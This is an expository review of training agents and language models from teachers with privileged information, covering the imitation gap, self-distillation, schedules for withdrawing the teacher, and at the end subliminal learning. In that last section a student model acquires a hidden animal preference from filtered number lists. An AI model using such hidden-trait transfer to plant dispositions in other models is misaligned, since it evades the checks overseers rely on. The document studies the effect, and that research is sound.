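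Newer experiments with adults, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), also found a loss. In the second experiment, 585 people worked on fraction problems. About half had an assistant based on GPT-5 that already had the solutions. After 11 problems, the assistant was removed without warning. On the last three problems, people who had had the assistant solved 71%, compared with 77% for people who had worked alone throughout. Those who had had the assistant also skipped slightly more problems (10% compared with 7%), but this difference could be due to chance. In the first experiment, the difference in skipping was larger and statistically significant.

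The loss was concentrated among the 61% of assistant users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the last problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or explanations. This fits the difference between GPT Base and GPT Tutor, but people chose how to use the assistant. People who had the assistant but never used it solved 89%, well above the control group, although both had worked without AI. These non-users were probably already more able or more motivated, even though a short pretest had found no significant differences between the groups. Lower ability or motivation could likewise explain some of the low score among people who asked for answers.

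The pupils in Turkey did not notice how little the programs had helped them learn. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less or done worse in the exam than the control group, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better. They would have got the same impression from their practice scores.

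## Experts that know more than the learner can observe

The pupils in Turkey could in principle have worked out every answer the chatbot gave them, because the exercises contained all the necessary facts. Other experts act on facts that the learner can't deduce. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a fruit-picking robot that learns from people. A person feels how hard a fruit is and leaves it on the branch if it isn't ripe. The robot has no sense of touch, so when it is unsure about a fruit, it should turn it around and inspect it from all sides. People never demonstrate this because they can judge ripeness by touch.

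The hardness of the fruit is *privileged information*, which the expert has and the learner cannot observe. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2021) calls the resulting difference between the expert's policy and the learner's policy the *imitation gap*.

### Two doors

Suppose a coin toss puts a prize of 10 behind one of two doors and a penalty of 10 behind the other. The expert knows where the prize is. The learner doesn't, but it can look before it opens a door, for a penalty of 1.

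The expert always opens the correct door and earns 10. In half of the recordings it goes left and in the other half right, and nothing the learner can see distinguishes the two halves. A clone therefore opens each door with probability ½ and averages 0. The best policy without the expert's knowledge is to look first, which earns 10 − 1 = 9 every time. The clone never looks, because the expert never does, and further recordings only make its estimate of ½ more precise. In Vuorio and colleagues' version of the game, the penalty is 100, so guessing is far worse:

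| Policy | Average with a penalty of 10 | Average with a penalty of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, opens the correct door | 10 | 10 |
| Imitator, guesses | 0 | −45 |
| Looks first | 9 | 9 |

Weihs and colleagues prove that this averaging is general. If o is what the learner observes in state s, the policy that minimises the imitation loss is

π_imitator(a | o) = E[ π_expert(a | s) | o ]

The clone's guessing is thus the correct solution to the problem its designer set, and better training can't remove it.

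Imitating an expert can be worse than the learner's best policy even when the learner has no way to find out what the expert knows. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) describes a game in which choosing the correct door gives a reward of 2 if it is the left door and 1 if it is the right, and choosing the wrong door gives nothing. An imitator guesses and averages 0.75, while a learner that always goes left averages 1. The recordings show which door the expert chose but not the reward for each choice.

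Small differences between what the expert and the learner can see can matter too. In the 2020 preprint of Weihs and colleagues' paper, a learner that could see only a few squares in each direction had to find a goal on a grid. It did nearly as well as possible when the expert could see equally far, and much worse when the expert could see slightly farther. But the widest gaps did not always give the worst results.

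### Imitating only where imitation can succeed

Weihs and colleagues' remedy, ADVISOR, has the learner imitate the expert only in states where it could have made the expert's choice itself. To find these states, they train an extra policy purely by imitation, using only what the learner observes. They then measure how far this policy is from the expert's, for example with the *KL divergence*

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log [ p(a) / q(a) ]

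which is 0 if the distributions p and q are the same. If d is this distance, the learner's loss in a state is

w × imitation loss + (1 − w) × reinforcement learning loss, with w = e^(−αd)

In front of the closed doors, the extra policy gives each door a probability of ½, while the expert is certain. The distance between them is log 2, so w is 2^(−α), or 1/16 if α is 4. The learner then learns almost entirely from reward and can discover that looking increases its reward. After the learner looks, the extra policy can reproduce the expert's choice, so w is 1 and the learner imitates the expert.

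The preprint tests this on a harder door game. One door always gives a reward of 1 but needs a code to open. Among the others, one gives 2 and the rest give −2, and only the expert knows which one gives 2. With four doors, a perfect imitator averages −2/3. In the experiments, imitation scored −0.59, reinforcement learning 0, and ordinary combinations of the two −0.17. ADVISOR scored 1, the highest average a learner can reach without the expert's knowledge.

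Weihs and colleagues designed that game to have a large gap. On the more ordinary task of finding an object in a simulated home, ADVISOR succeeded 29.9% of the time after full training, compared with 13.6% for imitation and 31.6% for reinforcement learning. After a tenth of the training, ADVISOR succeeded 22.7% of the time and reinforcement learning 11.1%. Selective imitation therefore learned faster than reinforcement learning on this task but did not lead to a better final policy.

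In *Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them*, Walsman, Zhang and colleagues (2023) study experts whose extra knowledge lets them earn more reward than any learner without it could. They give conditions under which a learner can still reach its own best policy from such an expert's advice alone. For other cases they propose ELF Distillation (Explorer Learning from Follower), which learns from rewards as well as advice. According to Li, Xie and Lu, this method shapes the rewards with the teacher's value function.

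In this example, the effect of potential-based shaping depends heavily on whose values serve as the potential. The expert's value is 10 both before and after a look, so with γ = 1 the shaped reward for looking is still −1. The value of a policy that imitates the expert is 0 before the look and 10 afterwards. Using those values as the potential makes the shaped reward −1 + 10 − 0 = 9, so the learner can tell at once that looking was a good move.

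### Adapting the expert to the learner's view

Li, Xie and Lu change the expert instead. They train a *guider*, which sees the hidden facts, together with the learner:

1. The guider acts and collects experience.
2. It improves its policy a little, using the rewards.
3. The learner imitates the improved guider as well as its own observations allow.
4. The guider goes back to the learner's policy, and the next round begins.

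The two-door example shows why the last step matters. Suppose the learner already opens the correct door after looking, and before looking it opens left, opens right or looks with equal probability. The average value of these three actions is (10 − 10 + 9)/3 = 3. A small improvement moves the guider towards actions worth more than 3 and away from actions worth less, in proportion to the difference.

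| Action | Push if the prize is on the left | Push if the prize is on the right | Average, which the learner follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open left | +7 | −13 | −3 |
| Open right | −13 | +7 | −3 |
| Look | +6 | +6 | +6 |

In each game, the guider moves most strongly towards the correct door. Over many games, these moves more than cancel out in the learner, and looking is the only action that becomes more likely. If the guider never returned to the learner's policy, it would soon be certain of the door and stop looking.

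Li, Xie and Lu prove that under idealised conditions the learner improves as if it had been trained directly by reinforcement learning. The guider helps because it does the difficult learning from rewards with full information, which makes the training signal less noisy. In practice they replace the complete reset with a penalty that keeps the guider close to the learner.

*Better than Your Teacher* (2024) applies a similar limit to language agents. Its expert may use privileged information but must stay within a set distance of what an expert without that information would do. Relying more on the privileged information improves the expert's own performance but makes it harder to imitate. *Distilling Realizable Students from Unrealizable Teachers* leaves the expert unchanged, but has the student query it selectively and restart from states the student can recover from.

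Vuorio and colleagues use the expert only to infer the goal. The learner infers from the recordings that the prize is worth having, then plans with its own uncertainty about the doors. But the recordings don't show how much looking reduces the score, so the designer has to estimate it. In the game with a penalty of 10, a rough estimate is enough, because looking beats guessing as long as it reduces the score by less than 10.

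### Mistaking effects for causes

A hidden fact can also mislead the learner about why the expert acted. If a person walks around an obstacle that a robot can't perceive, the robot learns to make the same detour when nothing is there, as *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out.

Extra information can cause a related error. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. In recordings of an expert driver, the light predicts braking well, because a driver who is braking now will usually still be braking a moment later. A clone that relies on the light instead of the road will keep braking once it has started, but nothing prompts it to start. The paper calls this *causal confusion* and reports that clones could do worse when their observations included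 the expert's previous action. Its remedy is to learn policies that rely on different possible causes, then choose among them by asking the expert or trying them out.

Suppose the game with two doors now lasts ten openings, the prize stays where it is, and the learner sees what it gets each time. In the recordings, the expert opens the same door ten times. This fits both the rule "open the same door as before" and the rule "stay if the door had the prize, otherwise switch". A learner with the first rule guesses once and repeats its guess, so it ends up with either 100 or −100 and averages 0.

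*Shaking the Foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) analyses this error in models that predict the next action from everything so far. If the expert opened the left door, the prize is certainly on the left, but if the learner opened it by guessing, the chance is still only ½. A model trained on the expert's recordings can mistake its own guess for the expert's informed choice and then act with unjustified confidence. It should treat its past actions as interventions, which carry no information about why someone would have chosen them.

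The expert can teach this by giving advice on the learner's own attempts, as in DAgger. When the learner opens the wrong door, the expert advises it to switch, so the learner learns that its previous choice was not evidence of which door is right. The learner then averages 0 on the first opening and earns 10 on each of the other nine, for a total of 90. Looking first would earn 99, but the expert still never recommends it.

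### Hidden facts that leave traces

A learner facing two closed doors can't tell which one hides the prize, but a walking robot can often infer what its expert knows from its own observations. One camera image doesn't show how fast the robot is moving, but several in a row do. Engineers can therefore train an expert in a simulator, where it reads the velocity directly, and distil it into a policy that sees only recent images. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) cites successes of this approach in robotics and autonomous driving, and investigates when it works better than plain reinforcement learning from the images.

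They find that much depends on how predictable the world is. Suppose a sensor gives a wrong reading 10% of the time. If the fact it measures stays the same, the majority of three readings is wrong only 2.8% of the time, and more readings lower the error rate further. If the fact changes at random at every step, earlier readings don't help and the error rate stays at 10%.

Song and colleagues prove corresponding results for a simplified model in which observations are misleading with probability δ. If the world is deterministic and the learner sees enough recent observations, the distilled policy falls short of the expert by only about δ, however long the task. If the world is random, the learner's departure from the expert grows with the number of steps in some tasks, and a longer memory doesn't prevent this.

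A reinforcement learner gets the same misleading observations but learns the best response to them. With one reading that is 90% reliable, a learner in the door game should always open the door it indicates, which earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 on average, before subtracting the penalty for taking the reading. An imitator reproduces the expert's average behaviour, so it opens the indicated door only 90% of the time. It is therefore correct in 82% of games and earns 6.4 on average. It could avoid this loss by always taking its most likely action, but that would not help if the best action were one the expert never takes.

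Song and colleagues tested both approaches on a simulated two-legged walker, a dog and a humanoid. Without added noise, a policy distilled with DAgger achieved the best results on all three tasks and reached them sooner than reinforcement learning did. Cloning was competitive on easier tasks such as the walker. When the team added random noise to the motors of the dog and the humanoid, reinforcement learning generally improved relative to DAgger as the noise increased, and outperformed it at high noise levels. Giving the policy more images also sometimes improved the results of reinforcement learning, but it did not improve the distilled humanoid.

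*Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) shows that distillation can fail if the expert acts very differently in states the learner can't tell apart. Song and colleagues made their expert's actions less sensitive to small differences by training it with extra motor noise. In tests at a noise level of 0.2, some experts trained with more noise than that produced better learners than the expert trained at 0.2, by a wide margin for the humanoid and a small one for the dog.

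### Language models that see the answer during training

A maths problem contains everything needed to solve it, so a language model lacks the solution only because it has not worked it out. In *on-policy self-distillation*, a copy of the model that sees the solution teaches the copy that doesn't. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, have the student write an answer ŷ to a problem x. At each token, the teacher, which also sees the reference solution y*, gives its probabilities for what should come next in the student's answer. Training then minimises the average over all tokens n of

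KL( p_teacher(· | x, y*, ŷ_<n) ‖ p_student(· | x, ŷ_<n) )

where ŷ_<n is the part of the answer before token n. The teacher writes nothing itself, and its parameters stay at their starting values.

Zhao and colleagues compared this with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that has the model attempt each problem several times and rewards the attempts that end in the right answer. If all attempts at a problem are right, or all are wrong, GRPO learns nothing from it. Self-distillation gives a signal at every token even then. The table shows average accuracy in percent on three sets of competition problems:

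| Qwen3 model | Before training | Imitating written solutions | GRPO, best result | Self-distillation, after 100 steps | Self-distillation, best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 61.8 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |
| 4 billion | 61.2 | 58.6 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| 1.7 billion | 37.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |

The best results are the highest scores reached during training, so they overstate how well both methods perform. After a fixed 100 steps, the gain from self-distillation was large for the smallest model but only 0.2 points for the mid-sized one. Self-distillation's clearer advantage is that it requires generating less text. It used one attempt of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each.

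The teacher's extra information can also be a *skill*, a piece of advice on how to do a certain kind of task. *RetireOPD* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the household tasks of ALFWorld. A model with 1.5 billion parameters completed 5.5% of the tasks without skills and 6.2% with them, so it had little to teach, and self-distillation brought the student to only 14.1%. The teacher completed 81.2% after reinforcement learning trained it to use the skills. A student that never saw the skills reached 71.1% by learning from this teacher, 72.8% from rewards alone, and 87.5% from both.

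### Losing the habit of checking

Stopping to check can help a model that is unsure of its reasoning, though it uses some extra tokens. A teacher that has the solution doesn't need to check. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) counted words such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe" in a 7-billion-parameter model's answers to 100 hard problems. Without help, the model used about 183 of these words per answer and got 30% of the problems right. When it was given the full solution, it used about 9 and got 98% right, and its answers were one-seventh as long.

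They then trained the model to imitate 800 of its own correct answers. Its accuracy on AIME24, a set of competition problems, fell from 54.8% to 51.0% when it had written the answers without help, and to 20.2% when it had written them with the solution in view. All the answers were correct, so the loss came from how the model had reached them. On-policy self-distillation with full solutions also lowered the model's AIME24 score, by about 40%. The loss was smaller when the teacher saw the solutions without the long reasoning that had led to them.

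The helped answers were both much shorter and more confident, so the effects of length and confidence are hard to separate. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) comes closer to separating them by training models on their own correct reasoning with only the expressions of uncertainty suppressed. Accuracy on AIME24 fell in all five models, from 80% to 43.3% in the largest.

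Self-distillation doesn't always have this effect. Kim and colleagues note that in chemistry it made answers shorter and quickly improved scores. They attribute the difference to the range of tasks. The student can manage without checking its first idea if new problems closely resemble the training problems, but checking matters more when the problems are unfamiliar.

Zhao and colleagues' gains in mathematics are harder to reconcile with these declines, since both teams used Qwen3 models and kept the teacher fixed. The results may differ because Zhao and colleagues limited how much any single word could contribute to the training loss. They had found that the teacher and student differed more on stylistic words than on mathematical ones. Without the limit, the smallest model's performance deteriorated. The limit may also have protected words like "wait". Repeating Kim and colleagues' experiments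 with the limit would test this.

The learner can also become overconfident. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) attributes this to training the learner to match an expert that usually sees only successful solutions and whose certainty rests on evidence the learner lacks. The direction of the KL divergence affects how overconfident the learner becomes. Suppose the prize is on the left in 70% of games and the expert opens the correct door 99% of the time. A learner that minimises KL(expert ‖ learner), the direction Zhao and colleagues used, opens the left door about 70% of the time. One that minimises KL(learner ‖ expert), the direction *The Illusion of Certainty* analyses, opens it 86% of the time, although the prize is still there in only 70% of games. Zhao and colleagues also got larger accuracy gains with their direction, but they did not measure confidence.

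The student may not learn much of the solution itself. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) replaced the correct solutions with solutions to other problems, general examples of good reasoning, or wrong solutions, and the student still improved substantially. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), a teacher that saw an unrelated problem with its solution produced better students on average than one that saw only the correct final answer. *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) also compares correct and incorrect reasoning as the teacher's context, and concludes that this context does not need to be verified.

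A student can't learn a problem's answer from a teacher that never saw it, so much of the gain in these experiments probably comes from a general way of working that any worked solution brings out in the teacher. Whether this helps depends on the student's existing habits. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, got worse with every kind of context tested.

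## When to withdraw the teacher during training

Yu and colleagues compared keeping the teacher throughout training with removing it partway through and continuing with rewards alone. Removing the teacher raised the share of the household tasks completed from 87.5% to 89.8% for their smallest student and from 82.8% to 93.8% for a student with 3 billion parameters.

Students of this kind minimise a loss with two parts:

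L = L_reward + λ · L_teacher

The first part falls when the student earns more reward, and the second falls when the student's choices become more like the teacher's. With a very large λ, the student only imitates the teacher, and with λ = 0 it learns only from rewards.

A single choice between two actions shows what happens in between. Suppose one action earns a reward of 1, the other earns nothing, and the teacher picks the rewarded action only 10% of the time. If L_teacher is the KL divergence from the student to the teacher, the policy with the lowest loss is

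π(a) ∝ π_teacher(a) · exp( r(a) / λ )

| λ | How often the best student policy picks the rewarded action |
|---|---|
| 10 | 11% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.25 | 86% |
| 0.1 | more than 99.9% |

If λ stays at 1, the student won't learn to pick the right action more than 23% of the time, however long it trains. Even a small λ can be harmful if the teacher almost never picks the right action. If the teacher picks it one time in a million, a student with λ = 0.1 ends up picking it only 2% of the time.

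The teacher is useful mainly at the beginning of training, when most attempts fail and provide little signal for GRPO, the algorithm most recent methods use. One untrained 7-billion-parameter model completed 0.26% of tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop. If all tasks were equally hard, about 98% of its groups of eight attempts would contain no success.

### Earlier methods

Schmitt and colleagues introduced this kind of loss in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Their agent learned 30 tasks in a three-dimensional world from rewards while imitating teachers that each specialised in one task. It needed about a tenth of the steps to match an agent trained from scratch, and its final performance was 42% higher.

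*Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) instead lets an existing policy, the guide, make the first moves of each attempt. On the six-square grid, the guide would move from D to B, and the learner would only have to discover that going right from B earns 10. Once the learner could do that, the guide would stop earlier, at A, and eventually it would make no moves.

*Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) considers a learner that chooses actions by their Q-values but whose teacher provides only a policy, so the learner has to find the values itself. Its method adds an imitation loss to Q-learning and gradually phases that loss out. Imitation raises the value of the teacher's action relative to the others, while Q-learning bases all the values on actual rewards.

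A learner can also finish imitating before it starts to learn from rewards. *Knowledge Transfer from Teachers to Learners in Growing-Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Emedom-Nnamdi et al., 2023) studies agents that collect experience in a few large batches. After pre-training, such agents can get worse before they improve. Demonstrations give the learner a good policy but no reliable values, so its first updates follow a critic that has learned very little. The model-free follower in Keßler and colleagues' maze had a similar problem when its expert left. The recent methods avoid this cause of the dip because GRPO uses no critic.

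### Students that overtake their teachers

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guide, Then Let Go*, set λ according to the student's progress. Their method, GATS, uses

λ = max( 1 − M_S / M_T, 0 )

where M_S is the student's average success rate over its last five training updates, and M_T is the teacher's average over the last five updates of its own training. A student that succeeds half as often as its teacher has λ = ½. Once M_S reaches M_T, the teacher leaves for good.

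The teachers were smaller than the students but had already trained on the tasks. The table gives average success rates in percent on household tasks, online shopping and simple science experiments.

| Teacher and student (billions of parameters) | Teacher | Student, rewards only | Student, λ fixed at 1 | Student, GATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 7 | 40.9 | 53.0 | 39.1 | 64.8 |
| 1.5 and 14 | 40.9 | 61.9 | 40.9 | 66.3 |
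| 3 and 7 | 50.8 | 53.0 | 51.2 | 64.7 |

With a fixed weight, every student finished within 2 points of its teacher, and all three did worse than students trained without a teacher. On the familiar science tasks, the largest student completed 25.3% before any training but only 17.5% after fixed-weight training with a teacher that completed 12.8%. With GATS it reached 52.1%, almost the same as with rewards alone (51.6%), as expected if GATS withdrew the weaker teacher almost immediately.

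Huang and colleagues tested when guidance stops helping by training eight checkpoints of a student for 15 more updates each, once with the teacher and once without. Guidance raised the student's success rate by 14 points when the teacher was 41 points ahead and by 2 when the teacher was 10 points ahead, but lowered it by 21 when the student was 10 points ahead. The better checkpoints had also trained for longer, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of the gap from that of the training stage.

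Whether λ has to follow the student's progress is less certain. When λ fell to zero in a straight line over 20 updates, the student averaged 68.3% on three of the test sets, close to the 69.7% of GATS. Straight-line declines over 40, 60 and 80 updates gave 59.6%, 63.3% and 63.5%, and it isn't obvious why 40 should be worse than both 20 and 60. The team tested each final model three times but did not report repeating the training, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

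GATS still did better than rewards alone for the same amount of computation, including the computation used to train the teacher. On WebShop, it reached 77.1% of the training tasks, compared with 64.0%.

### A correct move that the teacher penalises

In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, a student has to cool a tomato and put it in a microwave. It picks up the tomato, cools it in the fridge, goes to the microwave and puts the tomato inside, which earns the full reward. But the teacher gives going to the microwave a strongly negative score.

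The score for each token is log π_teacher − log π_student. If the student assigned a probability of 80% to the token it chose and the teacher would have assigned it 1%, the score is log(0.01/0.8), or about −4.4.

GRPO's reward signal can outweigh this penalty, but it gets weaker as the student improves. The signal measures, in standard deviations, how much better an attempt did than the others at the same task. The table adds the two signals for a successful attempt in a group of eight.

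| Successes in the group | Reward signal | Total with λ = 0.01 | Total with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1.00 | +0.96 | −3.4 |
| 7 | +0.38 | +0.33 | −4.0 |
| 8 | 0 | −0.04 | −4.4 |

When all eight attempts succeed, the reward no longer reinforces the correct move, and only the penalty for differing from the teacher remains. The student then drifts back towards the teacher until it starts to fail again.

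Huang and colleagues used a fixed weight of 1, while Yu and colleagues used 0.01. This may be why the teacher's performance limited students less in Yu and colleagues' experiments, where students who kept the teacher throughout training scored about 2 to 9 points above it. Removing the teacher added another 2 to 11 points.

Their method, RetireOPD, removes the teacher when two conditions hold. The student's success rate must have reached 90% of the teacher's, and the distance between their token probabilities must have stopped shrinking. The reason for the second condition is a short calculation. Let g be the direction in which changing the student's parameters raises the reward fastest, and h the direction in which it increases the distance D from the teacher fastest. Training moves the parameters along g − λh, so for a small step

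change in reward ∝ ‖g‖² − λ g·h

change in D ∝ g·h − λ‖h‖²

If D has stopped falling, g·h must be at least λ‖h‖². Unless h is zero, g·h is then positive, so earning more reward moves the student away from the teacher, and the teacher's term slows the improvement in reward.

The exact timing seems to matter less than removing the teacher at all. Yu and colleagues' student with 3 billion parameters scored between 89.0% and 93.8% under rules that removed the teacher at various points between steps 50 and 100, and 82.8% when the teacher stayed throughout. Each score comes from 128 tasks, so chance could easily change it by 2 or 3 points. The runs also seem to have differed in more than the rule, because dropping the condition on the success rate delayed removal from step 60 to step 100, and a rule with fewer conditions can't take effect later in the same run.

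Bringing the teacher back at step 90, after removing it at step 60, did not help. The student ended up behind one that had continued without the teacher.

### A teacher far ahead of its student

In *RELAY*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer open-ended questions in medicine and science. Another language model graded each answer against a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should include or avoid. The teacher was a frozen copy of the student's starting model with access to the rubric.

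A student with 1.7 billion parameters trained with the teacher for 200 steps, and its training then continued from the same checkpoint in four different ways. Because the four runs share their history, this is the cleanest comparison of what to do with a teacher. The table gives the average gain in score since shortly before the split.

| What happened to the teacher | Steps 270–300 | Steps 310–350 | Steps 360–390 |
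|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 4.14 | 4.71 | 5.06 |
| Kept at about a third of its weight | 3.45 | 3.73 | 4.11 |
| Replaced by a copy of the current student | 3.22 | 3.55 | 3.76 |
| Kept unchanged | 2.49 | 2.67 | 2.88 |

For the first 60 steps, the four runs stayed within 0.8 points of each other, and the run with the weakened teacher was briefly ahead. A shorter experiment could therefore have missed the advantage of removing the teacher.

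At step 140, the teacher scored 90.5 with the rubric in view and the student scored 40.4, so a ceiling at the teacher's level can't explain this result. But the student had stopped getting closer to the teacher. The training loss that measures the distance between them had fallen from 0.55 to 0.18 by about step 150 and stayed there, although the two models' most likely next tokens still differed at 56% of positions. Some of the remaining difference probably depended on the rubric, which the student could not see.

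From step 100 on, the teacher's gradient was also almost perpendicular to the reward gradient, with cosines between −0.11 and 0.05, so the teacher mostly pulled the student in directions unrelated to reward. The teacher also kept the student's word choices more random than they were after it was removed.

RELAY therefore removes the teacher when the distillation loss stops improving, regardless of the student's success rate. It compares the average loss over 20 steps with the average over the previous 20, and removes the teacher if the loss falls by less than 5% in five comparisons in a row. Zheng and colleagues tuned this rule on one combination of model and subject and reused it on three others, where it removed the teacher between steps 122 and 159.

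On the combination used for tuning, the rule removed the teacher at step 171, and the student scored 46.8 on the medical test. Removing it at step 140 gave 45.8, and removing it at step 200 gave 46.4. Keeping the teacher throughout training gave 44.2, and training on rewards alone gave 42.2. Each result comes from one training run, so the differences between the removal times are too small to show that the rule found the best moment.

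### Fading by weight, token or question

In *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) compared four schedules for using a teacher model to train a student in mathematics. Their method, TGPO, finds the teacher's most likely next token at each point in the student's own text and raises the student's probability of choosing it.

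| Starting weight | Weight reaches zero | Reward during training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | Never | Competitive at first, then an early plateau |
| 0.02 | At step 200 | Low early in training |
| 0.002 | At the final step | Below the best schedule |
| 0.002 | At step 200 | Highest at the end |

The second schedule starts ten times higher than the last but reaches zero at the same step, so its poor result counts against strong guidance rather than fast fading. Comparing the last two schedules supports ending training with a period without any teacher.

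The best schedule gave a modest benefit. On six mathematics tests, a 7-billion-parameter student averaged 45.6% with it, 44.1% with a constant weight and 43.4% with rewards alone. The teacher scored 68.6%, but only 46.0% when its output was limited to 8,192 tokens, so it is unclear how far the student remained below its teacher.

Lowering λ weakens good and bad guidance alike. *GIFT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) keeps λ at 1 but applies the teacher's loss to fewer and fewer tokens until none are left. At each token, it compares the direction in which the teacher would change the student's output with the direction favoured by the reward.

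When the teacher pushes a token's probabilities in the same direction as the reward, it adds little, because a larger step in that direction would have the same effect. The teacher adds something new without opposing the reward when its push is partly in the reward's direction and partly at right angles to it. It conflicts with the reward when part of its push is in the opposite direction. GIFT withdraws the teacher first from tokens where it conflicts with the reward, then from tokens without a reward signal, and last from those where it adds the most new guidance.

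On competition mathematics, GIFT scored 1.6 to 2.3 points higher on average than training on rewards alone, across three model sizes. It beat a fading weight by 2.9 points and a switch from pure distillation to pure reinforcement learning by 1.6 points. For the largest model, most of the improvement over rewards alone came from AIME25, which has 30 problems, and the difference there amounts to fewer than two problems.

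In *HuatuoGPT-3*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) decide separately for each medical question whether to use a teacher's answer. The student writes several answers and the teacher writes one. The teacher's answer replaces a randomly chosen student answer in the training group only if it scores higher than the student's best. The teacher can therefore stop helping with easy questions while it still helps with hard ones.

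This is a demanding condition. If answers were either right or wrong, a student that was right 20% of the time would get at least one right in 83% of groups of eight answers. The teacher would usually be withdrawn long before the student matched the teacher's average. Chen and colleagues give answers graded scores, which makes the effect less extreme.

In a pilot study, a student that always trained with the teacher's answers improved quickly and then levelled off, while a student trained with this rule kept improving. The complete method scored 67.2 on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, compared with 64.5 for imitation followed by reinforcement learning and 59.8 for reinforcement learning alone. The method also strengthens the training signal from words that the student would rarely choose, so these scores don't isolate the effect of withdrawing the teacher.

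A second pilot study used a teacher that wrongly praised "AHA-Medicine", a drug that Chen and colleagues had invented. The student received half the reward for repeating the teacher's claim and the full reward for recognising the drug as fictitious. A student that imitated first and then learned from rewards kept repeating the claim. With Chen and colleagues' method, the student initially learned the claim but later learned to reject it.

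### A weak teacher kept on purpose

Tan, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *ATOD*, never remove the teacher. Over the first 80 of 150 training steps, they lower its weight from 1 to 0.1 and raise the reward's weight from 1 to 2, so the ratio of teacher to reward weight falls from 1 to 0.05. They keep some teacher weight because a student that follows only its rewards may drift far from behaviour that worked.

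Across household tasks, shopping and questions that require a search engine, their students of three sizes averaged 70.6%, 71.6% and 71.1%, compared with 68.9% for the teachers. The students beat the teachers on household tasks and shopping but fell short on the search questions. In the example with two actions, λ = 0.05 would let the student pick the rewarded action 99.8% of the time even if the teacher picked it one time in a million. Rewards in real training have a different scale, but an anchor this weak need not noticeably limit how well the student performs.

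Huang and colleagues also tested ATOD, which did worse than GATS with all three of their model pairs. The difference was 3.5 points with the stronger teacher but 15 and 19 points with the weaker one. In Tan and colleagues' own experiments, the teachers were larger than the students. An anchor probably does more harm when the student could easily outperform the model it is anchored to.

There is little direct evidence that the anchor prevents drift. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, scores over six combinations of model and task averaged 83.9% with changing weights and 74.1% with constant weights. Nearly two thirds of that difference comes from the smallest student on WebShop. For other final weights, they published only the training curves.

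RetireOPD and RELAY remove the teacher but still penalise the student for moving away from its starting model, a penalty that ATOD does not have. In RELAY, this starting model is the former teacher without the rubric. The disagreement is therefore partly about which model should restrain the student, and less about whether to restrain it at all.

### Policy, values or world model

All these studies measure how well the student performs after the teacher is withdrawn, but none tests which kind of knowledge the student kept. A student that outperforms its teacher must have changed its policy somewhere. The average distance between the student's and teacher's token probabilities does not show whether the student kept the teacher's choices at the decisive steps, such as the move to the microwave, or only the teacher's phrasing.

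The students' values are harder to examine because GRPO trains no value function whose estimates could be compared with the teacher's. Researchers could instead train a probe to predict future reward from each model's internal activity. To examine the world model, they could use probes like those of Guo and colleagues, which tested whether a model represents the result of an action before taking it.

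Success on unfamiliar tasks is only indirect evidence that a student has learned what each action does. With the larger of its two teachers, Huang and colleagues' student completed 76.8% of the familiar household tasks and 76.6% of the unfamiliar ones, so it had clearly learned more than a fixed list of moves. But the household rules were the same in both sets, so a flexible policy would be enough, even without a model of what each action does.

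A better test would compare two students that succeed equally often, one that had a teacher early in training and one that learned only from rewards. The researchers could change the rules, for example by making the bathtub clean objects instead of the sink, and separately change which tasks earn a reward. If both students adapted equally fast to both changes, the teacher would mainly have saved training time. If the student that had a teacher kept going back to the sink for longer, it would have kept some of the teacher's habits long after the teacher's term was gone from its loss.

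## Traits passed on by distillation and what later training erases

A student that keeps going back to the sink is repeating something its teacher visibly did. But a student can also acquire a disposition that never shows in its teacher's outputs, even when it trains only on those outputs. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*.

### A preference hidden in numbers

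Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models. It works as follows:

1. The teacher gets a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's question) telling it that it loves a certain animal, such as wolves. It then continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and the separators between them.
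3. The student, a copy of the same model without that prompt, trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. The researchers ask the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each.

Before training, the model Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on the numbers, it mentioned them in up to 50.4%.

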